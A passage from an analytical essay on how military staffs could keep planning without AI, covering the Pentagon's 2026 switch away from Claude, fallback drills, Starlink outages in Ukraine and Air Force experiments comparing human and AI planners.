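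Other users delayed replacing Claude. Some were still building chains of automated tasks with it. Others expected the two sides to settle and prepared to switch back, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay for the same reason. People who expect to get their AI back have little reason to relearn the work themselves. Under jamming, the officers at the river crossing could likewise spend half of their 24 hours waiting for the link to return before they start planning by hand.

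Swapping Claude for another model takes minutes, according to a source close to Palantir cited by Scientific American. But Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software. New systems also need security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take over a month just to start moving operations in Iran to other products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

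The move went faster than Saunders expected. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had missed its 1 September deadline, but most of the move had taken little more than half the time in Saunders's lower estimate. The Pentagon may have cut out waiting time or tested the new systems less thoroughly, and a staff that now relies on them would want to know which.

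In early October the Pentagon stated that its use of Claude had ended, but it may not have been able to tell for sure. Michael had said in September that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago", yet BBC sources saw Claude there weeks later. He may have been wrong, or he may have meant only the main workflows, while Claude remained available in some part of the platform or at some commands. Either way, the Pentagon seems to have had trouble establishing where it was using Claude, even after ordering its contractors to report their reliance on it. Similarly, the accounting firm's staff could not list everything their program did.

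People also have to relearn what to check when the model changes. At Fort Polk, section chiefs caught reversed phase lines and bad travel times in the AI's drafts. A replacement might get those right but put the fuel trucks on the wrong road. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-rely on machines, warned in Scientific American that this risk would rise slightly early in the switch, because people would look for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. According to the magazine, the heaviest users were likely to be the most exposed, since they had built the most customised workflows. Nobody has published error rates from before and after the switch that would test these predictions.

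Reports conflict on how good the replacements are. An anonymous contractor told Reuters that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael, who had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. The companies released new versions in the months between the two statements, so both accounts may have been accurate when given.

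Civilian agencies cut off Claude much more abruptly. The federal personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's order, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of that week. These shutdowns were closer in speed to a crash or a jammed link than anything that happened in the Pentagon. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded only the shutdowns, not their effects on the agencies' work, and none of these agencies was directing a battle.

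### A second model as the fallback

The Pentagon responded mainly by buying more models. OpenAI and xAI moved onto its classified networks, and on 31 August their models also joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

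Some managers pushed their staff to use AI more. One official with access to the portal told Vincent that team members could not bring in a product unless they had run it through AI at least once, because using AI is "a different skill" they had to learn. Staff under that rule regularly practice using the new model but get no practice working without one.

We can therefore learn little from the removal about fallback planning capacity, because the Pentagon mostly did not use that capacity. Claude's role also limits the comparison. Reuters reports that the military's uses of AI include helping to plan operations, but Kahn described Claude as more of a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It sat on top of existing software and summarised information, with no connection to weapons. Removing it was probably more like taking the drafting tool from the brigade at Fort Polk than removing a system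 that devises the courses of action.

Michael's argument for having several models is still a good one. He said that, whatever one thought of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake in being "solely reliant on one model", since any model might fall behind its rivals. In March he had said that he wanted every supplier on the same terms because "I need redundancy". A second model protects a headquarters against problems that affect only one supplier, such as a broken contract or a fault in a new version. O'Brien and Toropin report that Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, expected minimal impact from Claude's removal because no part of its work depended on a single supplier.

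A second model can also keep up the volume of work. A commander who loses the AI in the middle of a war cannot find all the extra people that targeting took before Maven, but another model might fill the gap within a day if it is ready. In 2026, the Pentagon had a willing replacement supplier within hours of Trump's order and still needed more than six months to make the switch. To serve as a spare in a campaign, a model needs security approval, a connection to the data, tested workflows and staff who have already used it.

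A second model's value as a check depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an AI gets one march timing in ten wrong, and a staff checks it against another model that is equally accurate. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two will disagree on at least nine out of ten of the first model's errors, and an officer can recheck those timings. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, the staff will catch only about half of them, and the matching answers will make the rest look more certain. A headquarters could measure this overlap by giving both models exercise problems with known answers, which would be more informative than counting the suppliers under contract.

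Some overlap is likely because companies train their models on much of the same public text and with similar methods, and models can pick up mistaken judgements from that text. In the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which implies that officers can't examine the reasoning of its replacements any better than they could examine Claude's.

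Even unrelated models will fail together if they rely on the same faulty data. If Maven's map shows a bridge that the enemy has since destroyed, every model on the platform may route the reserve across it. The officers would then have false confirmation, as the Patriot batteries did when they confirmed each other's false missile. Human planners using the same map will be fooled too, but they can radio a scout to check whether the bridge is still there.

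Extra models on the same network give almost no protection against jamming. Suppose a brigade's link to the cloud is down on 5 days in 100, and each model is independently unavailable on another 2. With one model, the brigade goes without AI on about 7 days in 100. With two models, or even ten, it still goes without AI on about 5. A model running on a machine inside the command post would keep working when the link was lost, but only with data that had arrived before the cut. Someone would also have to keep it up to date and practise using it.

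The suppliers may not be independent of each other. OpenAI said it had sought protections similar to Anthropic's, and Scientific American reports that the company later had to amend its agreement to add limits on surveillance after a backlash from its employees and the public. Ma reports that one of OpenAI's senior robotics engineers resigned over surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation. If the Pentagon asks for a use that many AI researchers oppose, it could face the same dispute with several companies at once.

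A single government order can also remove both a model and its backup. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A headquarters that used one of them and kept the other in reserve would have lost both for nineteen days. At the pace of the Claude removal, that is too little time to bring in another supplier's model, yet it is more than six times as long as the brigade at the river has before the enemy arrives.

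### Losing a model by order and losing faith in it

The Pentagon removed Claude because of Anthropic's terms, not because the model's answers were wrong. Three days before the order, Hegseth had told the company's representatives that the model had "exquisite capabilities". The Pentagon said it distrusted the company, which it feared might tamper with a later version. Staffs could therefore keep using what Claude had already produced, and finish work in progress before moving it to another system. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the transition if the Pentagon chose another supplier.

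A commander who stops trusting an AI's output has a harder problem than changing suppliers. Suppose a brigade learns at noon that its AI has been underestimating the length of every march by half an hour. The battalions are already moving on orders based on those timings, and the reserve may reach its ford too late. The staff has to find out which orders depend on the bad figures, then decide which movements to stop and which would be more dangerous to interrupt. To do that, it needs to know the reasons behind the plan, which a new supplier would not provide.

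Another model could recalculate the marches in seconds and produce a new plan long before the officers could, but the staff would first have to judge whether it has the same fault. Switching models would fix an error peculiar to the first one, but not an error from a road database that both use. Until someone finds the cause, the commander has no good reason to trust either model. The people looking for the cause need to be able to work out a march time by themselves.

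The six months' notice also gave the Pentagon an unusual chance to test how well its staffs could plan without AI, because many of them still had Claude but knew they would lose it. A command could have had one section do a week's planning by hand, then compared the result with plans from Claude and from its replacement. The risk would have been small, since the section could have used the AI if it got stuck. If any command did this, it has not published the results.

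## Drills for working without the network

Armed forces can find out how they would manage without a machine by switching it off in a reversion drill. Existing drills mostly take away satellite navigation, digital maps or communications. None of those systems makes plans, so experience with them only partly applies to an AI planner. But the US Navy once stopped practising a fallback and then had to rebuild it, and army staffs could end up doing the same.

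### The sextant at Annapolis

To find a ship's position by the stars, a navigator measures their angles above the horizon with a sextant, notes the exact time, and calculates the position using an almanac and printed tables. The US Naval Academy at Annapolis taught this for more than a century, until GPS made the calculations seem unnecessary. *Naval Academy Reinstates Teaching of Celestial Navigation* (HughPickens.com) dates the end of the teaching to 1998, after a curriculum review. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's announcement, gives 2006 for the academy and 2000 for the Navy's officer training at civilian universities. Perhaps the full course ended in 1998 and the last lessons in 2006.

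ExecutiveGov quotes an officer in the academy's navigation department as saying, "We went away from celestial navigation because computers are great." He added that the problem was the lack of a backup. In 2015 the head of the Navy ordered the subject back into the curriculum. Arneson mentions jamming, cyber attacks, electrical faults and broken satellites, but no ship that got into trouble because it lacked a sextant, so the Navy seems to have acted on the risk alone.

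HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* reports that GPS can place a ship within yards, while even a skilled star navigator may be off by several miles. Star navigation is therefore accurate enough for crossing an ocean but not for entering a harbour in fog. A navigator who knows the likely error allows for it by keeping well clear of rocks, and a staff planning by hand could do much the same. Its march times will be less accurate than the AI's, so it should send the reserve to the ford earlier and leave more room between columns on the road.

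The academy fitted three hours of star navigation into an existing course, with slides, homework and tests. Nearly 600 midshipmen also encountered it on summer training cruises. The Navy's Surface Warfare School at Newport gives 26 hours, including practice with a sextant, according to Ocean Navigator. The magazine calls the subject a "stepchild" at Annapolis. Three hours is enough to explain the method, but hardly enough to train a navigator. An army could likewise give a short lecture on the seven planning steps and then report that all its officers had been trained in manual planning.

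By 2015 expertise was also getting scarce. "The old celestial navigators all passed away," an 88-year-old told the Los Angeles Times (2015). The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for civilian ships, had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors, Captain Timothy Tisch, shared his materials with Annapolis. An army could deliberately preserve planning skills in the same way by having one staff college or a few headquarters always plan by hand. Planning needs this continuous practice more than navigation does, because each new weapon makes a textbook on defending a river out of date, while the movements of the stars don't change.

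Tisch also told Military Times (2015) that good navigators use one system to check another. Officers who do that practise the old skill in their routine work, so they depend less on special drills to keep it. Staffs would get the same kind of practice from parallel planning.

### Paper maps in the command post

Army units once reported their positions by radio, and a soldier at headquarters moved their markers on a map. Small Wars Journal's *When the Screens Go Dark* describes how tracking devices replaced this with icons that move automatically across a shared screen. As a backup, Army doctrine still calls for command posts to keep a paper map and handwritten records up to date while the screens are working. It also has each unit write a communications plan with a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency method.

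The map is useful only if someone keeps updating it, because an old map shows where the brigade used to be. Updating it takes up a soldier's time all day and brings no visible benefit until the screens fail, so the job is easy to drop. Between 2022 and 2024, observers at the Army's training centre in Germany saw supply headquarters struggle with paper products, and listed them among four subjects to practise at home.

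At the National Training Center in California's Mojave Desert, a full-time opposing force jams the radios of visiting brigades. Its current and former officers told Breaking Defense (2026) that visitors often cannot keep fighting effectively on backup systems once their networks fail. The officers blamed this partly on a lack of technical versatility but more on a lack of mental adaptability, and one complained of "an over-reliance on technology". They have seen many brigades, but only as opponents, so they can tell that a headquarters has slowed down more easily than they can tell why.

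The U.S. Army's *Logistics Evolution at the National Training Center* describes a brigade that had one support site collect supply reports. The site could switch between satellite links and a simpler radio network, so more reports got through, and the brigade could still see what it had and what it needed to replace.

Practice on paper is easy to arrange. In December 2019 an Army Reserve brigade trained its junior soldiers on paper methods during an exercise in which the staff otherwise shared slides and files by email and cloud (Wang, *'Old-school way' in a high-tech environment*, 2019). Realistic jamming is harder to arrange. According to the blog post *Can AI Solve the Army's EW Training Deficit?* (2026), units need outside clearance to jam signals at their home bases, so many of them first experience jamming in the desert. A drill that removes only an AI planner doesn't need this clearance,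 because a trainer can disable the accounts.

A staff could pass every paper-map drill and still be unable to plan. To plan by hand, officers need to know where the reserve is, which the map shows, but they also have to decide where it should go.

### Losing Starlink in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine have lost satellite links in combat, usually at times they did not choose. They relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to carry drone video, direct artillery and connect command posts. A serviceman says in *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) that with live drone video, one Ukrainian artillery unit could open fire within three to five minutes of starting to observe a target. Without the video, crews have to wait for someone to relay the coordinates, and they shoot less accurately.

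On the night of 24 July 2025, a software failure at SpaceX took Starlink down along the whole front for about two and a half hours. Ukrainian crews flew some missions without video and used strike drones for reconnaissance, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025). They postponed other missions, according to Polskie Radio's *Ukraine says Starlink outage crippled frontline comms for 2.5 hours* (2025). The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations* reports that the service failed again in September and began to return after just over half an hour. Outages this short are a weak test of a fallback, because a unit can wait out much of the outage instead of using the fallback.

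Russian forces lost Starlink for much longer. They had been using terminals bought through third countries, increasingly to guide drones. On 27 January 2026, a drone reportedly controlled through Starlink hit a passenger train and killed six people. Ukraine and SpaceX then cut off fast-moving terminals, and later every terminal not on an approved list. Ukraine's defence minister announced the list on 2 February, and OSW (2026), a research centre in Warsaw, dates the cut-off to 5 February, so the Russians had a few days' warning at most.

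Russian troops went back to radios and wired field telephones, a Ukrainian communications specialist says in The Insider's *No connection*. Many of the radios were civilian Chinese models that needed repeaters beyond 10 to 15 kilometres, and Ukrainian forces could listen in on them. In an intercepted communication, one soldier said his side had only "radios, cables and pigeons" left, according to Naber (2026), in *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline*. Troops who tried a Russian satellite service complained that they needed the internet to look up the code for aiming the dish.

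Some of these substitutes were dangerous. The dishes were so large that they often gave away company and battalion command posts. Other Russians paid for false registrations to get their terminals back, and Ukrainian hackers posing as a registration service collected the locations of nearly 2,500 terminals. Staff officers who lose their AI planner could make a similar mistake by pasting the brigade's plan into a chatbot on someone's phone. Because people under pressure will use whatever still works, the people running a drill should watch for this.

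The effect of the Starlink cut-off on the Russians is hard to separate from other events at the time. Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in under a week by one count, or 49 by a stricter one. But Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area, and the Russians were losing access to the messaging service Telegram, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian Forces Press Local Counterattacks as Russian Assaults Slow After Starlink Cutoff*. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that a NATO official linked the gains to the cut-off but did not specify how much of them it explained. According to Trench Art, the head of Estonia's military intelligence centre said that losing Starlink had disrupted Russian command and fire orders, but that he could not say the chain of command had collapsed.

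The fall in combat engagements after 1 February was mostly a return to normal from an unusually violent day. There were 338 engagements that day and no more than 200 a day over the following week, compared with a daily average of about 180 for January and February.

Ukrainians estimated that the Russians would need up to six months to rebuild their chains of command. By November, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia was using its own satellite network, Rassvet, for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). The Russian army had made do with a poorer substitute while it waited for a replacement system, as the Pentagon did when it no longer had Claude.

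Ukraine then partly lost its own connection. On 14 October 2026, drones using Starshield, SpaceX's military service, began losing their connection above 160 kilometres an hour. The limit fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and rose again a day later, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Kuragina reports that recorded hits on Russian equipment on the first day were 71 percent below the previous month's average, though this figure comes from one project's count of a single day. Several operations failed, and one commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones that night.

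Crews had to keep testing which speeds worked under the Starshield limits and adjust their tactics. The limits ended on 24 October, and President Zelensky announced their return on 12 November. Military sources said that they applied only over Russian-occupied territory, Myronyshena (2026) reports in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. In early December Kyiv and SpaceX still disagreed about the cause, which SpaceX said was a technical issue, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*. A drill in which a trainer unplugs a cable is much simpler than this. Officers may have to use a system that only partly works, under rules that change daily, without knowing whether the enemy, the supplier or an ally is responsible.

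These all test communications, not planning. The Russian officers who lost their video feeds made their own plans before the cut-off and kept doing so afterwards, with less information and slower orders. We can't tell from their experience what would have happened if Starlink had also been choosing where they attacked. We can learn more from it about execution. The Russians had been sending small groups of infantry between Ukrainian positions and guiding them almost step by step over the link, a tactic that depends on constant contact. A brigade would have the same weakness if its AI rescheduled the reserve every few minutes.

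### Reid's competence line

Someone has to decide what planners should be able to do unaided before anyone can design a drill for them. Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, proposes that leaders draw a "competence line" by deciding which tasks to give to machines, which ones people and machines should share, and which ones soldiers must be able to do on their own. Commanders would then train and assess their people against those decisions. Reid wants the Army to use AI and thinks it needs the speed, but she worries that soldiers may no longer understand the tasks, assumptions and decisions that AI takes over from them.

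The brigade at the river crossing might let the AI format orders and draft the synchronization matrix. Officers might work with it on mission analysis and war-gaming. But they would have to calculate march times, maintain running estimates and devise at least one workable defence without it.

A brigade still needs the AI's tasks done after the AI has stopped working. It can't send out a defence plan without some kind of order and timetable, even if it gave both jobs to the AI years ago. For every task it hands over, a headquarters should therefore decide whether its staff could skip the task for three days, could do a rougher version by hand, or must keep the full skill. For a defence plan, a one-page order and a timetable on a whiteboard might be enough.

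Drawing the line also requires someone to list all the tasks, which the Finnish accountants could not do for their program. A drill can reveal some tasks missing from the list, such as keeping fuel trucks off the reserve's road.

A training requirement also does little without a standard. The Navy declared star navigation a core skill for its officers but gave it three hours at the academy. War on the Rocks argues that officer education should cover work both with and without AI, because the tools may be unavailable when officers need them most. A headquarters should specify what its planners must produce unaided, how quickly and how well, and then test them against that standard.

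### What a planning drill would measure

The simplest measure of a drill is the time between the AI stopping and the battalions receiving an order they can act on. The brigade at Fort Polk took about 23 hours to produce each full order with AI's help. Suppose the same staff needed 36 hours without AI, and the enemy was due in 72. Its battalions would have 36 hours to prepare instead of about 49, roughly a quarter less. A rough order after six hours might help them more than a complete one after 36, so trainers should record the times of both.

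A fast plan is no use if it doesn't work, so officers from another unit could judge the plans without knowing which ones the staff made with AI. They would apply the handbook's tests, such as whether the brigade has the time and forces for the plan, and then play it out against an opponent who is trying to win. Ten plans are too few to measure a staff's success rate precisely. If seven of them are workable, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to between 60 and 79 percent. No brigade will write a hundred plans in drills, so an army would have to give many brigades similar problems and pool the scores.

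A headquarters used to an AI may also be fighting at a pace its staff cannot sustain alone. Suppose the battle produces 30 decisions a day that need staff work, and the staff can prepare 12 without the AI. After two days, 36 are waiting, and events have probably settled some of them badly. Trainers should record how many decisions the staff handles each day, which ones it chooses, and how long the others wait. A staff is coping if it picks the 12 most important and leaves the rest to its battalions, rather than working through them in order of arrival.

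The hardest thing to test is whether officers can continue a plan that the AI has half carried out. Trainers could let the AI run the defence for the first day and a half, then switch it off with two battalions on the move and half the reserve across the river. Within an hour, the staff would have to state where each unit is, which order it is following, what is due to move next and what should stop. Using the full record, the trainers could then count the movements the staff missed and the new orders that clashed with old ones.

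Cutting off the AI during a drill would also test the staff's record-keeping. The Fort Polk officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, recommend keeping a single authoritative version of every product, with version control. Otherwise, two battalions may be acting on different versions of the AI's order when the AI stops. Trainers could have some staffs continue the AI's plan and others halt everything and start again, because no one knows which is safer and a commander who loses the AI will have to choose.

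All these scores need a baseline. The same staff should also solve a similar problem with its AI running, to show how much worse it performs without the AI. Scores from headquarters that have not adopted AI, or scores taken just before they adopt it, would help show whether the staff's own skill has declined, which the first comparison can't establish.

### Whether to warn the staff, and what to switch off

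If trainers announce a drill a week ahead, the staff will print maps, reread the handbook and make sure its best planner is on shift. Such a drill is useful for teaching and shows what the staff can do when prepared. An unannounced drill at three in the morning shows whether the paper map is up to date and whether anyone on the night shift can time a counterattack. A staff that does well only with warning has the skill but poor habits, while one that does badly both times needs teaching.

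A surprise drill can be dangerous when real vehicles are moving or troops are firing live ammunition, so trainers would need a separate safety radio and the power to stop the exercise. A reasonable compromise is to announce the month of the drill but not the day. The staff shouldn't know when the drill will end either. If officers expect the AI back at six o'clock, they may wait for it, as some federal users did when they thought the Pentagon would settle with Anthropic. Trainers could also restore the link for ten minutes and cut it again, to see whether officers drop their own plan each time the link returns.

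A drill that removes only the AI simulates a crash or a commander's loss of trust in the system. Removing the data as well simulates jamming, and also tests the running estimates, the paper map and the radio operators. Many drills remove everything at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a poor result.

Suppose a staff runs two drills and needs 26 hours to produce a usable order when it loses only the AI, and 50 hours when it loses the data too. Its planners can work fairly well without the AI, and it should work on its estimates and its map. If it needs 50 hours in both drills, its main weakness is planning itself. The drills would need different problems of similar difficulty, since officers would remember the first solution. Half the staffs should lose only the AI in their first drill and the other half should lose everything, because any staff will probably do better the second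 time.

### The time drills take

Planning by hand takes up time that officers could spend learning to use the AI better, and the AI may be what wins the war. A brigade that plans superbly on paper but is mediocre with Maven would be at a disadvantage whenever its systems worked. The Navy reasoned similarly when it dropped the sextant, and it had a point, because GPS is better on almost every day at sea.

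The drills need not take much time. Two 24-hour drills a year, plus an hour a month on small tasks such as working out march times or writing a one-page order, would take 60 hours, or about 3 percent of a 2,000-hour working year. The drills would also need judges and people to play the enemy, who have other work to do. Two drills a year is probably near the minimum. If officers stay for two years, about a quarter of the staff changes every six months, and people lose half of their gains in accuracy on an unpractised physical skill in roughly the same time.

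Whether the drills are worthwhile depends on how often the AI will be unavailable. Suppose the 60 hours of drills make a staff 1 percent less effective on days when the AI works and 20 percent more effective on days when it doesn't. The drills then produce a net benefit if the AI is unavailable on more than about one day in 21. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either effect. But the calculation treats every day as equally important, which probably understates the value of drills, because an enemy who can jam the link will try to do so on the day of the attack.

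Some of the time spent on drills without the network also helps train staff to use the AI. Section chiefs who can work out for themselves how long a reserve needs to reach a ford will also catch the AI's mistakes when it is running.

If well-practised staffs still managed only a small fraction of the decisions a battle required, the objectors would be right, and more drills would be a poor use of time. The Army would do better to equip the command post with a model that runs without a network link, or to fight in a way that needs fewer decisions from headquarters.

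## Human and machine planners on the same problems at Nellis

How much a headquarters can do without its AI depends on how often its staff practise planning and how well they plan compared with the machine. In autumn 2025 the US Air Force gave people and AI tools the same planning problems. The best tool produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were usable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of theirs were usable.

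The figures come from the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH-3. Richards and Arrington use these figures to open their case for smaller staffs, though they note that the winning tool had help. The tool also had other advantages.

### An hour, twenty pages and a drifting ship

A squadron from Nellis Air Force Base hosted the experiment at its unclassified site in downtown Las Vegas. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, six companies and one military team brought AI tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel did the human planning. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that the organisers mixed junior and senior people. It dates the event to December, but an official photograph shows Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, briefing participants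 at the Las Vegas site on 24 September.

Participants had one hour to work on the problems. Some were ordinary air force work, such as planning an airstrike or redirecting aircraft whose home base had been damaged. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* describes more obscure ones, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

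People and machines received the same briefing pack of about 20 pages. Its contents ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, including each weapon's chance of defeating a given target. A course of action might consist of a bomber's route and the tankers, jamming and reconnaissance the bomber would need. To count as "viable and tactically valid", it had to work with the fuel, time and forces available.

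The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and cyber attacks. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants were used to classified networks with real performance data, but here had unclassified substitutes. The organisers also kept them under pressure, and many forgot or misremembered what they had read, whereas "the computer does not forget," Ohlund told Breaking Defense.

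The 48 percent therefore comes from people working in a hurry on problems they had not trained for. A brigade staff that has practised river defences for years should do better at the crossing. But an AI lets a headquarters take on work its officers know little about. If the AI then stops working, those officers will face unfamiliar problems, much as the people in Las Vegas did.

The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a command post, somebody would have to keep doing that as the situation changed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider access to data the main obstacle to wider use of such systems, because much of that data is in slides and spreadsheets that each unit formats differently.

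The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical people. Henley gives no scores for the other tools or for the best human crew. If the second-best tool scored 70 percent, a headquarters that bought it would improve much less on its own officers' planning.

The experiment covered only one of the 13 steps that the Air Force project counts between a problem and an executable plan. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use. One lieutenant who took part called some of the output "about 80% solutions", which gave her a good starting point. The experiment corresponds roughly to course of action development in the Army's seven-step routine. It did not test whether the AI could find the tasks implied in a division's order, or whether anyone could use the result to command the battalions.

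### A closer contest in the summer

The results were more even in DASH-2, held a few months earlier, where the task was to choose the best available weapon for a target. The tools answered in under ten seconds with about the same accuracy as people, according to Henley in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 percent. If that tool was typical, people did considerably better in DASH-2 than the 48 percent they scored in the autumn, perhaps because the task was closer to their normal work.

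Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the machine took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the machine's options were workable. For instance, it might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for clouds that would block the sensor's view. He attributed this partly to the developers having only two weeks.

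The autumn results don't show that the companies had fixed this kind of mistake. In DASH-3 the organisers introduced weather by announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight was delayed. A tool can plan around a closed airfield without accounting for how clouds affect a sensor.

Two companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander can read 300 options, so the software has to rank them, and an officer who sees only the top three leaves most of the choice to the machine. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, argues that headquarters now lack "the willingness to say no" more than they lack time. He worries that AI will produce plausible plans that hide where someone needs to use judgement.

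### Forty minutes for a usable plan

The average time needed to get one usable option reflects both speed and quality. If an attempt takes 19 minutes and succeeds 48 percent of the time, the average is 19 ÷ 0.48, or about 40 minutes. For the best tool, assuming each attempt takes a full minute, the average is 1 ÷ 0.97, or just over one minute.

This assumes that each attempt produces one option, that someone can tell at once whether it is usable, and that attempts are independent, so that a failure does not make the next failure more likely. Henley does not specify whether the 19 minutes produced one option or several. The gap changes a good deal with the first two assumptions:

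| Assumption | People | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| One option per attempt, no time spent checking | 40 minutes | 1 minute |
| Three options per human attempt and ten per AI attempt, as in DASH-2 | 13 minutes | 6 seconds |
| One option per attempt, five minutes to check each | 50 minutes | 6 minutes |

Five minutes of human checking cuts the AI's speed advantage from nearly forty times to eight. Checking then takes up most of the total time with the AI, so a headquarters that wants to go faster will be tempted to check less.

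The least realistic assumption is that attempts are independent. A crew that does not understand jammers will probably fail on its second attempt for the same reason as on its first. At the extreme, people might always solve the same 48 percent of the problems and never the rest. They would then need 19 minutes for a problem they could solve, and extra time would not help with the others.

The brigade at the river could tolerate even the slower pace. Producing three usable courses of action at 40 minutes each would take two of its 24 planning hours. The difference in speed matters more in a headquarters where problems keep arriving. Thirty problems a day would take one crew 20 hours by hand, leaving little time for the other twelve steps.

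### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool in one experiment. The first identified what could be done about a target, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to it, and the third built courses of action. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for each tasking a week earlier, but could do five or six in that time with the tool (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*).

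That works out at about ten minutes per tasking, much slower than the seconds and single minutes of 2025, probably because this figure covers people and machine working together on several steps. That also makes it a better guide to daily use. But it is one officer's impression, and his team had gained a week's practice in between. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the data analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled the previous results.

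In a later round, a crew led by a Space Force officer worked both with and without the companies' tools while software tracked its performance. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no scores for either condition. Ohlund said future experiments would use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would be closer to the choice between fighting forward and letting the enemy's lead units cross.

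None of these rounds tested fallback planning capacity, because the people working without AI had not spent months depending on it. But the Air Force has most of what such a test needs, including hour-long problems, judges and a routine for running crews without tools. It could score a crew planning by hand, have its members use AI every day for a year, and then score them again without it on new problems of similar difficulty. Comparing them with a second crew that planned by hand all year would show how much of any change was due to the AI.

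### "The machine said it was okay"

The Air Force experiments mainly measured what people and machines produced. Two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 showed more about what happens when people work from a machine's answer. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a war game about the Pacific in which one team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The instructors at first discouraged the team from using AI. As soon as they allowed it, the players asked Donovan for a solution.

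Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this half an hour into the game, yet one still defended the plan because "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to change course and nearly lost. Psychologists call this anchoring. People who have seen one answer tend to stay close to it, even after they find reasons to reject it.

In the other exercise, student strategists worked out an American response to a Chinese cyber attack. Neither the students nor the AI mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator noticed this and said students had been leaving Taiwan out since it faded from the news. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models, by design, cannot reason about something they have no precedent for.

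That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. One omission by GPT-4o is weak evidence of what newer models can do, and nobody had asked it to look for missing factors. The students, who could reason about new situations, also missed Taiwan. Human planners who read the same news can overlook the same factor, just as two AI models can, so a human plan is not automatically an independent check on a machine's.

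The anchoring is more worrying for staffs, because it can happen even when the model is good. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that people think about a problem before they put it to an AI. But the team in their war game started without AI and still adopted the AI's first answer, which suggests that a delay is not enough. Officers probably need to write down their own plan, with reasons, before anyone opens the AI's.

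### What parallel planning is for

Parallel planning makes it routine for humans and AI to plan the same problems. It gives officers practice, provides a check on the AI, and leaves the headquarters with a backup plan. These benefits depend on officers making their own plan before they see the AI's. Officers who start from the AI's plan practise editing rather than planning, tend to repeat its mistakes, and end up with a backup that fails for the same reasons as the original.

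Practice is the easiest of the three to get, because human planners learn something even from making a bad plan if they review it afterwards, as Go players review their games, and find out why it was bad.

The check works better when the people are better planners. If people and AI failed as often as they did in DASH-3, and their failures were unrelated, then out of 100 problems only the human plan would be unworkable in about 50, and only the AI's in one or two. Officers whose plan differed from the AI's would be right to suspect their own plan nearly every time, and would soon stop looking for the AI's mistakes. But if a practised staff on familiar ground and an AI with untidy data each produced workable plans 90 percent of the time, each would be the only one to fail in nine cases out of 100, so a disagreement would be well worth investigating.

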